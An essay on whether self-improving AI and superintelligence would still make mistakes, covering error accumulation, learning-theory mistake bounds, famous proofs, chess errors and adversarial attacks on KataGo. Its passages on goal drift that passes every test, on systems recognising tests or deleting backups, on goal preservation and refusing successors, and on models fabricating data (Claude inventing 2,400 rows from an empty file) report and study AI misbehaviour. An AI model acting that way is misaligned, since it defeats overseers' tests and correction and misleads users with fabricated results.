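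Even an accurate score can mislead. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's score on coding problems doesn't match its potential to produce better descendants. An agent could gain a few points from a change that made its code harder to improve. Their system therefore judges an agent by its descendants' results, and it outperformed earlier methods while using less computing time. This approach reveals such harmful changes, but only after several generations and only if the descendants' scores are reliable.

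### Copying errors in software and in genes

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2015 that errors would accumulate in self-improving software. If testing misses a fault, the next version inherits it and may add another, until the system no longer improves or no longer works. Yampolskiy also pointed out that improving general-purpose software in one area can make it worse in another, so it can be unclear whether a new version is better.

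Whether errors accumulate depends on how strongly something selects against them. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out a precise version of this condition in 1971, for molecules that copy themselves. Suppose a gene sequence has L letters and each copied letter is wrong with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L. If the original reproduces A times as fast as its mutants, it survives in the long run only if

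A × (1 − u)^L > 1

If the original sequence reproduces twice as fast as its mutants, more than half of its copies must be perfect for it to persist. If it reproduces ten times as fast, just over one in ten must be perfect. When copying errors exceed this "error threshold", mutants crowd out the original. With one error per 10,000 letters, selection can preserve a sequence of up to about 6,900 letters in the first case and 23,000 in the second. Many RNA viruses make roughly one mistake each time they copy their genome. Organisms with much longer genomes depend on molecular machinery that checks and repairs the copies.

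The model partly supports Yampolskiy, because a high enough error rate destroys what earlier generations achieved. But it also shows that a process can preserve useful information even when most of its copies are faulty, provided the faulty ones do clearly worse.

The comparison with software fails in several ways. An AI system proposes changes for a reason and can test them before adopting them, while mutations are random. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most of the errors would come from bad design. A developer can also restore a saved version, whereas evolution can't bring back an extinct ancestor. These differences favour software. But Eigen's model needs many competing copies, and a company may have only one leading system. A self-improving system might also change the standard by which it is judged, which a gene can't do.

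When A equals 1, selection doesn't favor the original over its mutants, so the original gradually disappears at any error rate above zero. Our ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C in this way, probably because their diet supplied enough of it. By the same reasoning, repeated self-modification would tend to erode any property that the tests don't measure, including a goal.

### A changed goal that passes every test

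Developers can save old versions, release new ones in stages and ask outsiders to test them. These measures work well against a change that makes a system visibly worse. A system whose goal has changed but that still passes every test is harder to deal with. The new goal might lead to the same behaviour as the old one in every situation tested, or the system might recognise tests and behave well until they are over.

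Saved versions are useless here until somebody suspects a problem. The developers would then have to identify the last good version, and if the change happened many generations ago, restoring that version would lose much of the progress since. They would also need to keep control of the saved copies and of the decision to restore one. If the system had spread beyond its developers' computers, or could delete the archive, they would no longer be able to reverse the mistake.

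A staged release can expose differences in behaviour that tests miss only because they are rare. Suppose the changed goal leads to bad behaviour in one task out of 100,000. A thousand tests have about a 1% chance of including such a task. A limited release covering 100,000 tasks has a 63% chance, and one covering a million is almost certain to include at least one. Someone still has to recognise the behaviour as bad. But if the system misbehaves only when it has enough power to succeed, a limited release may never give it that much power.

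Tests also can't establish the failure rates that a billion modifications would require. If a developer observes n independent modifications and none fails, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show in this way that the rate is below one in 100 billion, the developer would need about 300 billion modifications without a failure. Stronger evidence would have to come from understanding how the system works, as it does for chips.

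Outside testers are valuable mainly because the system can't modify them, but an outside test must eventually change. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) describes a "verifier gap" that opens when a system invents a new concept. The old evaluator may be unable to judge the concept, because part of the concept's value lies in problems that nobody could state before. Cao and Yang suggest keeping some apparently useless ideas until their value becomes clear, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps low-scoring agents. This helps avoid discarding good ideas, but it doesn't show whether a proposed change to the evaluator would improve or corrupt it.

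The system might try to prevent changes to its goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent with almost any goal has reason to preserve it, since its future versions are more likely to achieve the goal if they still pursue it. This protects the goal only if the agent correctly predicts how a modification will affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its present goal. An agent with this tendency would also defend a goal that was already wrong.

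Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, goes further, arguing that a system may refuse to build a successor that might not share its goals. On this view, the outcome depends on the order in which systems become able to improve themselves, recognise the danger and align an improved system. A system that could improve itself but couldn't yet recognise the danger might go ahead recklessly. Salib considers the safer orders much more likely. If so, the fear of harmful self-change could slow self-improvement more than the mistakes themselves. But companies currently decide when to train a successor, so a model's reluctance would matter only if it could influence them.

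With these protections, a self-improving system can tolerate a high rate of mistakes in most of its changes. Tests that the system doesn't control reveal faulty tools, slower code and weaker training methods, and developers can undo them. Developers only need to catch such mistakes before too much work depends on them. The system must be nearly perfect only when no outside check would reveal a mistake and nobody could later reverse it. The most likely examples are changes to the system's goals, to the evaluator that approves later modifications, and to people's ability to restore an earlier version.

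A developer could therefore let a system change its tools and training code thousands of times a month, while allowing very few changes to its evaluator and examining each one for weeks. Premise 4 is right about those few changes. They would limit the speed of the whole process only if the system soon needed a new evaluator to keep improving. Cao and Yang's argument suggests it would need one eventually. Training makes it harder to separate the risky changes from the rest. Developers can't yet adjust a neural network's abilities while guaranteeing that its goals stay the same, so every newly trained model could be one of the changes that has to go right.

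## Whether perfect reasoning would still produce mistakes

Whether a system that reasoned perfectly could get every important change right the first time depends on what counts as a mistake. A mistake of reasoning is a conclusion that the available evidence doesn't support, while a mistake of fact is a false conclusion that is still the best one the evidence allows.

Hoffmann and colleagues made a mistake of reasoning when they averaged a quantity they should have summed, because they already had everything they needed to get it right. Physicists who believed in the ether in 1860 were mostly making a mistake of fact, because nobody yet had an instrument that could show they were wrong.

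Greater intelligence can remove mistakes that better thinking about the same evidence would have avoided, but even a perfect reasoner will get some facts wrong when its evidence is inconclusive. If it is 90% sure of each of 1,000 claims, about 100 of them will be false, and it needs more evidence to be wrong less often.

Eliminating even mistakes of reasoning would require unlimited computing power. In chess, for example, the rules contain everything a player needs to know, so any move that turns a won position into a draw or a loss is a mistake of reasoning. But nobody has enough computing power to work out perfect play from the opening position.

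A perfect reasoner would also sometimes choose an answer that it expected to be wrong. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a patient with a 10% chance of cancer. Suppose that missing a cancer does 1 unit of harm and that treating a healthy patient does 0.01. Treating the patient then does 0.009 units of harm on average, and not treating does 0.1. Treatment is the better decision, even though nine out of ten such patients don't have cancer. A researcher reasons in the same way when trying an unlikely idea because it would be very valuable if it worked.

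### How few mistakes a learner can make

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, analysed a learner that answers a series of yes-or-no questions and finds out after each one whether it was right. It starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. For each question, it gives the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses predict, then crosses out every hypothesis that predicted wrongly. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the list was wrong too, so the list shrinks by at least half. The true hypothesis always survives, so the learner can make at most

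log₂ N

mistakes. With 1,024 hypotheses, that is 10 mistakes, and with a million it is 19. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only one.

In some cases no learner can do better. Suppose the 1,024 hypotheses cover every possible pattern of answers to ten questions. An opponent who chose each correct answer after the learner had guessed could make all ten guesses wrong, because some hypothesis would always fit. If the correct answers were instead picked at random, every learner would get five wrong on average, however intelligent it was.

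Other problems are much easier. If exactly one of a thousand components is faulty, a learner that keeps answering "not faulty" will make only one mistake before it knows which component is faulty.

The formula limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. Littlestone points out that the learner might face the same easy question over and over before it meets one it gets wrong, so a long run of right answers doesn't prove that the mistakes are over.

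Littlestone's result also assumes that the truth is on the list, that the learner always receives correct feedback, and that it has enough computing power to consult every hypothesis. Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth later relaxed the first two assumptions with a learner that gives a hypothesis less weight after a wrong prediction instead of crossing it out. If the best hypothesis is wrong m times, this learner makes at most about 2.4 × (m + log₂ N) mistakes. For example, if there are 1,024 hypotheses and the best one is wrong five times, the learner makes at most 36 mistakes.

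Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had proposed a more ambitious learner in 1964. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and each extra bit in a program's length halves the weight it gives to that program. Its errors depend on the complexity K of the true process, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Marcus Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's result that the total expected squared error is at most

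(ln 2 / 2) × K

The error here is the gap between the probability the learner gives to the next observation and the true probability. For a process with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the squared errors add up to at most about 347 on average, even if the learner goes on predicting forever. On average, then, at most about 35,000 of its predictions can be off by ten percentage points or more.

If the process involves no chance, the learner makes only a finite number of wrong guesses, which *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* puts at roughly K. As in Littlestone's proof, this is because if the learner always guesses the outcome it considers more likely, each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight.

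If the process does involve chance, even a predictor that knew the true probabilities would make mistakes. Hutter shows that the learner makes few more than this predictor. If the predictor made a million errors on a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the learner would make at most about 38,000 more, an increase of less than 4%.

No computer can run Solomonoff's learner exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Practical systems must use a narrower range of hypotheses. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) describes a predictor that, in the long run, does as well as the best rule in a broad class of computable rules on every sequence of zeros and ones, however the sequence was produced. But if every rule in the class predicts a sequence badly, the predictor may do badly too.

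### Trying inferior options

Littlestone's learner finds out the right answer whatever it predicts, but a researcher who spends a month on one design doesn't learn how another would have done. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins analysed this kind of problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the result of the one it chose.

They proved that any generally good strategy has to keep trying the inferior options. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) states the result for T trials: in the long run, the learner must choose each inferior option at least about

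ln(T) / D

times, where D measures how easily the learner can tell that option's results from those of the best one. A "generally good" strategy is one whose losses grow very slowly whatever the true rewards are. Chan (2022) gives the exact condition, which is that losses grow more slowly than any power of the number of trials. This rules out a strategy of always choosing the first option, which would make no mistakes if that option happened to be the best and would lose on every trial if it wasn't.

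Suppose one design succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. In a million trials, the learner must try the worse design about 680 times, or 0.07% of the time. In a billion trials, it must do so about 1,000 times. If the better design succeeded 90% of the time, about 27 tries of the worse one in a million trials would be enough.

These are dead ends, not mistakes of reasoning, because a learner that refused to accept them would risk settling permanently on the wrong design. They are also very rare, and a more intelligent researcher could make them rarer by inventing a more sensitive test, which would increase D.

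### Does skill have to come from failure?

The "too clean" objection by juggins rests on the claims that skill comes from failure and that there is always a harder problem. Thought alone also can't produce some knowledge. juggins argues that an AI trained only on nineteenth-century knowledge couldn't have arrived at quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at very small scales, without new observations.

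The point about quantum mechanics seems mostly right, though some of the evidence existed by 1900. Hot objects didn't glow as the physics of the time implied they should, and nobody could explain why heated gases gave off light only at particular wavelengths. A superintelligence might have guessed from this that energy comes in fixed amounts, as Max Planck proposed that year. But the experiments that revealed the atomic nucleus were about a decade away, and those that showed electrons behaving like waves came in 1927.

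Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, makes the limit exact. For two theories A and B and some evidence E,

P(A|E) / P(B|E) = [P(E|A) / P(E|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If both theories predict the evidence equally well, the ratio in square brackets that contains E equals 1, so the evidence doesn't change their relative probability. The reasoner can still prefer the simpler theory, but to find out whether that preference is right, it needs an experiment for which the two theories predict different results.

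Intelligence matters a great deal in choosing that experiment. Suppose there are 1,024 possible theories. If each experiment rules out half of those that remain, ten experiments are enough to find the true one. A researcher whose experiments ruled out only one theory each might need 1,023. So a superintelligence in 1900 would have needed new observations, but perhaps far fewer than physicists made.

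The claim that skill comes from failure is weaker. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human experts and finds that practice improves skill only with good feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters, who soon find out how they did, tend to perform well. Clinical psychologists and parole officers get much less feedback, and experience helps them less. Failure is one kind of feedback, but success can also provide it, since a correct prediction can rule out rival theories.

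*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves a formal counterpart to the claim that there is always a harder problem. For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each prediction produces such a sequence. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, so making the predictor more sophisticated doesn't remove the problem.

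But this sequence is hard only for the predictor it was built to defeat, and a slightly different predictor could predict it perfectly. Nature doesn't adapt to a researcher's weaknesses in this way, though a human or AI opponent might. A system can also choose which problems to attempt. It would fail often if it always worked at the limit of its ability and rarely if it chose much easier problems, so a high failure rate may partly reflect a choice to attempt hard ones.

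### Could simulation make mistakes disappear?

A commenter replying to juggins agreed that a superintelligence might make mistakes, but expected almost none above some extreme level of intelligence. Such a system would build simulations that matched its observations instead of fitting a formula directly to the data. It would use a simulation of atoms to find simple rules for molecules, then use those rules to simulate cells, and so on up to people and the whole world.

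The argument is strongest on the amount of data needed. Suppose a formula contains a million independent numbers, each of which takes 10 bits to specify. There are then 2^10,000,000 possible versions, and by Littlestone's formula a learner could make up to 10 million mistakes before finding the right one. A simulation, however, may contain millions of identical parts that all obey the same few rules. If it has only 20 adjustable numbers, also 10 bits each, the limit is 200 mistakes.

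This advantage depends on the simulation having the right form, as the commenter acknowledged. A perfect simulation based on the physics of 1890 would have predicted that a hot oven gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. This would have exposed a useful conflict between the theory and the measurements, but it wouldn't have supplied the missing theory.

Some systems are also unpredictable even to someone who knows their laws. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives the example of weather, in which small errors in the initial measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as precisely adds only about 20 days to the forecast. A simulation that replaces atoms with simpler rules for molecules or cells adds further error, because those rules are approximations.

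Still, the paper concludes that people are probably far from these limits. Its main evidence is a forecasting tournament run by Philip Tetlock's research team. The best volunteers, who had no special expertise in most of the subjects, predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted them 100 days ahead. They also outdid professional analysts with access to secret information. Better reasoning therefore removed many errors that might have seemed unavoidable in an uncertain world. A system that can keep observing and adjusting its plans also has less need for long-range forecasts.

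The commenter conceded the most important limit on recursive self-improvement, which is that a system can't simulate a more intelligent successor without in effect building it. It can study smaller versions and extrapolate, as AI developers do now, but that is how the mistaken scaling rule came about. The commenter answered that a wise system would take its time, because the universe may last a trillion years and a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by spending an extra thousand on planning. That might well prevent mistakes, but self-improvement would no longer be fast.

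### Problems that need new concepts

Littlestone's formula fails if the true hypothesis isn't on the list. Cao and Yang argue that in the deepest kind of research it usually isn't, because the answer may depend on a concept that nobody has invented. They call the difficulty of inventing such concepts the "vocabulary gap". For example, before anyone had the concept of entropy, a measure of disorder, a physicist couldn't have stated many of the laws of heat.

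One objection is that Solomonoff's learner already considers every program, so it can't lack any concept that a computer could express. Cao and Yang's argument is therefore about real systems, which can search only a limited number of possibilities. They count a new concept as useful if it shortens the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own definition and lets the system find some solutions it couldn't find before.

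For example, suppose a solution is a string of 12 symbols in a language that has 10 symbols. There are a trillion such strings. Suppose we then add one symbol for a new concept that shortens the solution to 6 symbols. The larger language has only about 1.8 million strings of that length. A system that could test a billion candidates would be certain to find the 6-symbol version but would have little chance of finding the 12-symbol one.

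Cao and Yang illustrate what they think is missing by imagining a model that has never encountered mathematics and sees pictures of five apples, seven chairs and three people. They doubt that any current system would invent the concept of number and keep it for later use. They acknowledge that the program DreamCoder does something similar on a small scale, by turning recurring pieces of code into reusable functions. OpenAI's 372 mathematical results don't settle whether current systems can invent such concepts, because the model was working on problems that mathematicians had already stated.

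The missing concept might be hard to notice. If every hypothesis on Littlestone's list makes a wrong prediction, the list becomes empty and the learner knows something is wrong. A learner that works with probabilities gets no such clear signal and may settle on the least bad theory available. It could reason flawlessly with the concepts it has and still pursue a wrong direction for a long time, as astronomers did with epicycles.

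### Wrong, but not predictably wrong

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way it will be wrong. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives the example of a superintelligence that estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. It won't get the exact number, but you shouldn't expect to know beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could follow your reasoning and lower the estimate itself.

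The closest familiar case is the price of a heavily traded share. Prices are often wrong, as sudden crashes show, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move next month. Anyone who could predict this would trade on it, and the trading would shift the price until the opportunity disappeared.

Alignment Research Center's *Research update* calls a similar idea the "principle of unpredictable errors". If G is a method of estimating a quantity Y from a set of arguments Π, then

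G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0

The formula means that the method's best estimate of its own error is zero. If that estimate were anything else, the method could improve its answer by adding the estimate to it. The researchers who proposed the formula also found important drawbacks in it, so it is a first attempt at a definition.

An efficient agent can still make large and frequent errors. Its estimates could all be off by 30%, as long as nobody could tell which were too high and which too low. If it gives each of 100 predictions a 90% probability, you can be fairly sure that about ten will fail, but you can't tell which ten.

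The concept is therefore a good reply to someone who names a particular blunder that a superintelligence would make, because an efficient system could foresee any blunder that a person can. It does not rebut the general claim that a superintelligence would make mistakes.

Efficiency is also a demanding standard. Arbital points out that an efficient agent must be able to consider every useful hypothesis people can, so a system that lacked an important human concept wouldn't qualify. A system might also be efficient in one field but not in another. A critic commenting on the article added that AI's economic value and danger don't suddenly change when a system becomes better than people in every way. By the same reasoning, a system could greatly speed up AI research while still making some errors that people could predict.

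Overconfidence is one predictable error that such a system might make, and it would be easy to correct where results arrive quickly. If a system gives 90% probabilities to 100 predictions and only 70 come true, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the system can lower its confidence in similar cases. But it can't make this correction for questions that take ten years to settle, or for decisions it makes only once.

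### Would a superintelligence know that it could be wrong?

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore accused people who warn about AI of assuming a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". His main example was a story in which an AI that is supposed to make people happy decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, and goes ahead even though people protest. Loosemore argued that the story makes sense only if the AI can't consider that its reasoning has gone wrong.

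Loosemore argued that a superintelligence would know its reasoning is fallible. Many of its concepts would be vague, new information could overturn its beliefs, and its probabilities would contain errors. Changes to its reasoning software could affect its conclusions in unexpected ways. It would often have to stop a search early, so its answer could depend on where it stopped. A system that knew all this but acted as if it were infallible would contradict itself, and he doubted that such a system could ever have become superintelligent.

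*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replies that nobody holds the doctrine. Yudkowsky and others who tell such stories expect the AI to listen to the protests, understand them and update its beliefs. It would realise that its designers now regard its goal as a mistake, but it would carry on because they gave it the goal of making people happy, not the goal of doing what they want.

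Loosemore answered that by the doctrine he had meant this case, in which the AI sees overwhelming evidence that its plan conflicts with the purpose of its instructions and follows them literally anyway. Another commenter suggested "value infallibility" as a better name. An AI can doubt every belief about how to achieve its goal, but it cannot learn from observation that the goal itself is wrong unless its designers have given it a way to question the goal.

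The reply is right that a system can admit mistakes of fact and reasoning without changing its goals. A system with the wrong goal might make neither kind of mistake. Loosemore was right to doubt that advanced AI would read instructions in a rigidly literal way, since today's language models usually interpret requests in context. But a system that understands what people want won't necessarily act on it. Both sides agree that a superintelligence would know its beliefs could be wrong.

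Fallibilism is the view that any belief could turn out to be wrong. One argument for it dates from the second or third century, when Sextus Empiricus pointed out that nobody can prove a general rule by examining some of its cases, because an unexamined case might break it, and that nobody can examine infinitely many. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* accepts this but holds that it doesn't prevent learning and means only that a reasoner should never give such a rule a probability of 100%.

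Karl Popper built a theory of science on the same asymmetry. No number of white swans proves the claim that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that scientists should propose bold theories and try to refute them, and that a theory that survives is still a conjecture. Even a refutation can be mistaken, because it relies on other assumptions that may be wrong, as Michelson's estimate was in his first ether experiment.

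In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch extends Popper's view to all knowledge, arguing that it grows when people guess at explanations and then find and correct the errors in them. He expects even the best explanations to contain misconceptions, and this would apply to a superintelligence's explanations too. He rejects the idea behind Solomonoff's learner, that knowledge comes from extrapolating past observations, because extrapolation doesn't create new explanations.

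Deutsch's fallibilism supports premise 3, that greater intelligence doesn't remove wrong turns. But he thinks progress has no upper limit as long as people keep correcting their errors, and his argument sets no minimum time for a correction. He believes that people can already understand anything that can be explained, and that a machine could therefore surpass them only in speed and memory. If he is right, a superintelligence would make the same kinds of mistakes as human scientists but could correct many of them much sooner.

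## The mistakes of the most capable people and machines

If Deutsch is right, any reasoner, however capable, will make mistakes. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence yet, but exceptional mathematicians and superhuman board game programs provide some evidence of how mistakes change as ability rises.

### Two famous proofs

In 1932 John von Neumann, one of the most capable mathematicians of the 20th century, published a proof about quantum mechanics that physicists cited for decades and that many of them now consider a blunder.

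Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how likely each result of a measurement is. Some physicists hoped that particles had further properties, called hidden variables, that determined the result. Von Neumann concluded that hidden variables could exist only if quantum mechanics was "objectively false".

Von Neumann's argument used the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Quantum mechanics obeys this rule even for quantities that nobody can measure at the same time. He also applied it to imaginary groups of particles with identical hidden variables. Every particle in such a group would give the same result, so the average would be that result.

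The spin of an electron shows the difficulty. A measurement along any axis gives +1 or −1, in suitable units. For the diagonal between two perpendicular axes, x and y, quantum mechanics uses

(spin along x + spin along y) / √2

If hidden variables fixed all three values for one electron, the diagonal value would have to be +1 or −1, but the formula would give 0 or about ±1.41. Hidden variables therefore can't satisfy the formula for each electron. Quantum mechanics requires it to hold only for averages over many electrons.

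The philosopher Grete Hermann criticised this step in 1935, and Mermin and Schack agree with her in *Homer nodded* (2018). Von Neumann saw that hidden variables would break at least one of his four assumptions. He blamed the two that connect physical quantities to the mathematics of quantum mechanics, and never considered giving up the rule about averages. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), scientists almost completely ignored her criticism for nearly 30 years. David Bohm published a working theory with hidden variables in 1952, but the flaw was still not widely known. John Bell, who later called the proof "silly", rediscovered the flaw, and it became widely known only after he published it in 1966.

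Some philosophers of physics think the critics were wrong. Dieks (2018) argues in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* that von Neumann claimed only that a theory with hidden variables must differ fundamentally from quantum mechanics. Bohm's theory does differ, because measurements in it don't generally reveal properties that the particles already had. Dieks adds that leading physicists of the 1950s understood this. On this reading, the rule about averages merely defines what a sum means for quantities that nobody can measure together. Mermin and Schack reply that another of the four assumptions already provides a definition, so the rule is a further claim that could be false. *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) takes a middle view, that the mathematical result is correct but von Neumann read too much into it. This fits his strong claim that quantum mechanics would have to be false for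 hidden variables to be possible.

Either von Neumann overlooked a doubtful assumption in a fairly short argument, or Hermann and Bell misread it. Either way, somebody very capable made a mistake of reasoning, because no new experiment was needed to avoid it.

Andrew Wiles's best-known mistake was in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. He announced the proof in June 1993. According to the Abel Prize (2016) biography, he had worked on it in secret for seven years. Nautilus reports that a journal divided the 200-page manuscript among six reviewers, one of whom spent two months on it with a colleague. A reviewer found the error later that year. Wiles repaired it with his former student Richard Taylor, and the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2014) dates the correction to 19 September 1994.

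Wiles's proof had a gap that a sufficiently careful reader could find by following each step, and a proof-checking program would have stopped there. The same program would probably have accepted von Neumann's derivation, because the dispute is about whether one of his starting assumptions was reasonable. More care helps with gaps in reasoning, but finding an unreasonable assumption requires someone to question what others take for granted.

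### Chess programs and perfect play

Two famous cases can't show how often people of this ability make mistakes. In chess, the rate can be measured, because computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used these tables to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores what might follow. They tested about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces, and counted a mistake only if a move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared an early network, which had barely begun to learn, with the strongest one available in May 2021. These are the error rates across all the positions:

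| Network | Without search | With a 400-step search |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

Training and search together reduced mistakes from about two million to 714. With three pieces on the board, the strong network with search made no mistakes.

In one four-piece endgame that Haque and colleagues examined closely, search removed every mistake in positions only a few moves from the result, but left some in positions further away. Without search, the network made more mistakes at distances that few positions have, perhaps because it had rarely seen such positions in training. Search occasionally introduced a mistake. In one position the network favoured the winning move, but its inaccurate estimates of later positions led the search to choose a drawing move. The program settled on the winning move only after about 2,700 steps.

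Endgames with four pieces are a tiny and unusually simple part of chess. Haque and colleagues note that the best programs get varied results when they play themselves, so the programs must still make mistakes in full games. But the measurement shows that a more capable system can make thousands of times fewer mistakes at the same task.

Some of the mistakes chess programs make would surprise a human player. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested the networks of two leading programs without search. When Stockfish's network had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, it threw away the win in only 0.26% of winning positions. In 87% of those mistakes the pawn was under attack, and people seldom fail to take the last pawn when they can. Adding a small search greatly reduced both programs' mistakes in the endgames where Sadmine and colleagues tried it.

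Strong play can also be much less accurate than in these endgames. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Chomp, in which players take turns biting squares from a grid. Each bite removes the chosen square and everything below it and to its right, and the player who must take the poisoned corner loses. On square boards, where the first player can win by a simple rule, the program played perfectly in sample games. On a 10-by-11 board, it found a winning move only 47% of the time when there was one.

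Kong and colleagues then added the correct moves to the training material, and the program's score in full games on that board rose to 100%. The same network could therefore play those games perfectly, but it hadn't learned to do so from self-play. On random positions from the same board, it still reached only 83%. In Connect Four, similar help raised the share of best moves from 79% to 85%, and none of the 60 games was perfect. That standard is stricter than the one for chess because it counts a slower win as a mistake.

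### A superhuman program that loses to a bad player

An average error rate can hide a weakness that an opponent can exploit in almost every game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could consult KataGo's network while choosing its moves, and training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which made KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72%.

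The attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and used the same method, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

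KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one new version, even though that version searched very little. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it began to win again with a variation of the same trick.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three stronger defences: more examples of the attack, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving, and a different type of neural network. The table shows how attackers did after training against each defence.

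| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Examples of the attack, 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More examples, 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder and worked well against attacks the program had already faced. After the nine rounds, it lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier attackers. But it didn't learn the general lesson, which people can easily teach a novice. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

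The new type of network had the same weakness as the old one, so the cause is probably self-play or deep learning in general. A program that learns by playing itself has an opponent with the same blind spots, so the opponent may never force it into the positions it misjudges.

A research system may never face an opponent like this, so the Go results could exaggerate the danger. But recursive self-improvement creates a similar risk, because a large search for high scores tends to find an evaluator's weaknesses even if nobody intends to exploit them.

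### Consistent and inconsistent errors

KataGo's weakness is a consistent error, which returns whenever the same kind of position does. Other errors vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind language models make. For numerical answers, the average squared error is

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, all of it from variance. Averaging many answers brings the second model close to 100 but leaves the first at 110.

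Hägele and colleagues used one version of this formula for multiple-choice questions and another for programming tasks, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This wasn't only because harder questions need more reasoning. Long attempts at a question were less consistent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate.

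This need not contradict METR's data, in which repeated attempts at a task usually had the same outcome. An agent can fail a task every time, but in different ways. Hägele and colleagues recorded which individual tests each program passed, so they could detect such differences.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, the share of error due to inconsistency fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. This share can rise even as models become more consistent, if bias² falls faster than variance. For example, if bias² falls from 20 to 5 and variance from 20 to 10, the share rises from a half to two-thirds.

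In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of several sizes to imitate a simple procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias again fell faster than variance as the models grew. The larger models seemed to learn the goal before they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

Inconsistent errors are the less serious kind in research, because a system can often expose them by repeating the work. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias didn't change. Repetition is less useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

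These tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues expect a different result where training rewards the wrong thing. As models become more capable, their other errors would shrink towards zero, and most of the remaining error would come from consistently pursuing the wrong target.

### Inventing data to finish the job

Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, gave seven language models research tasks that could not be completed honestly, such as analysing an empty file or using a service without an access key. The only right response was to stop and explain the problem. The models misbehaved or did unsound work in 34.2% of 231 runs. Human judges classed 15.6% of the runs as misconduct and 18.6% as merely flawed.

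When data were missing, all seven models made up data and differed only in whether they disclosed it. Claude once received a file with column headings and no data. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average temperatures and vibration levels for machines that didn't exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

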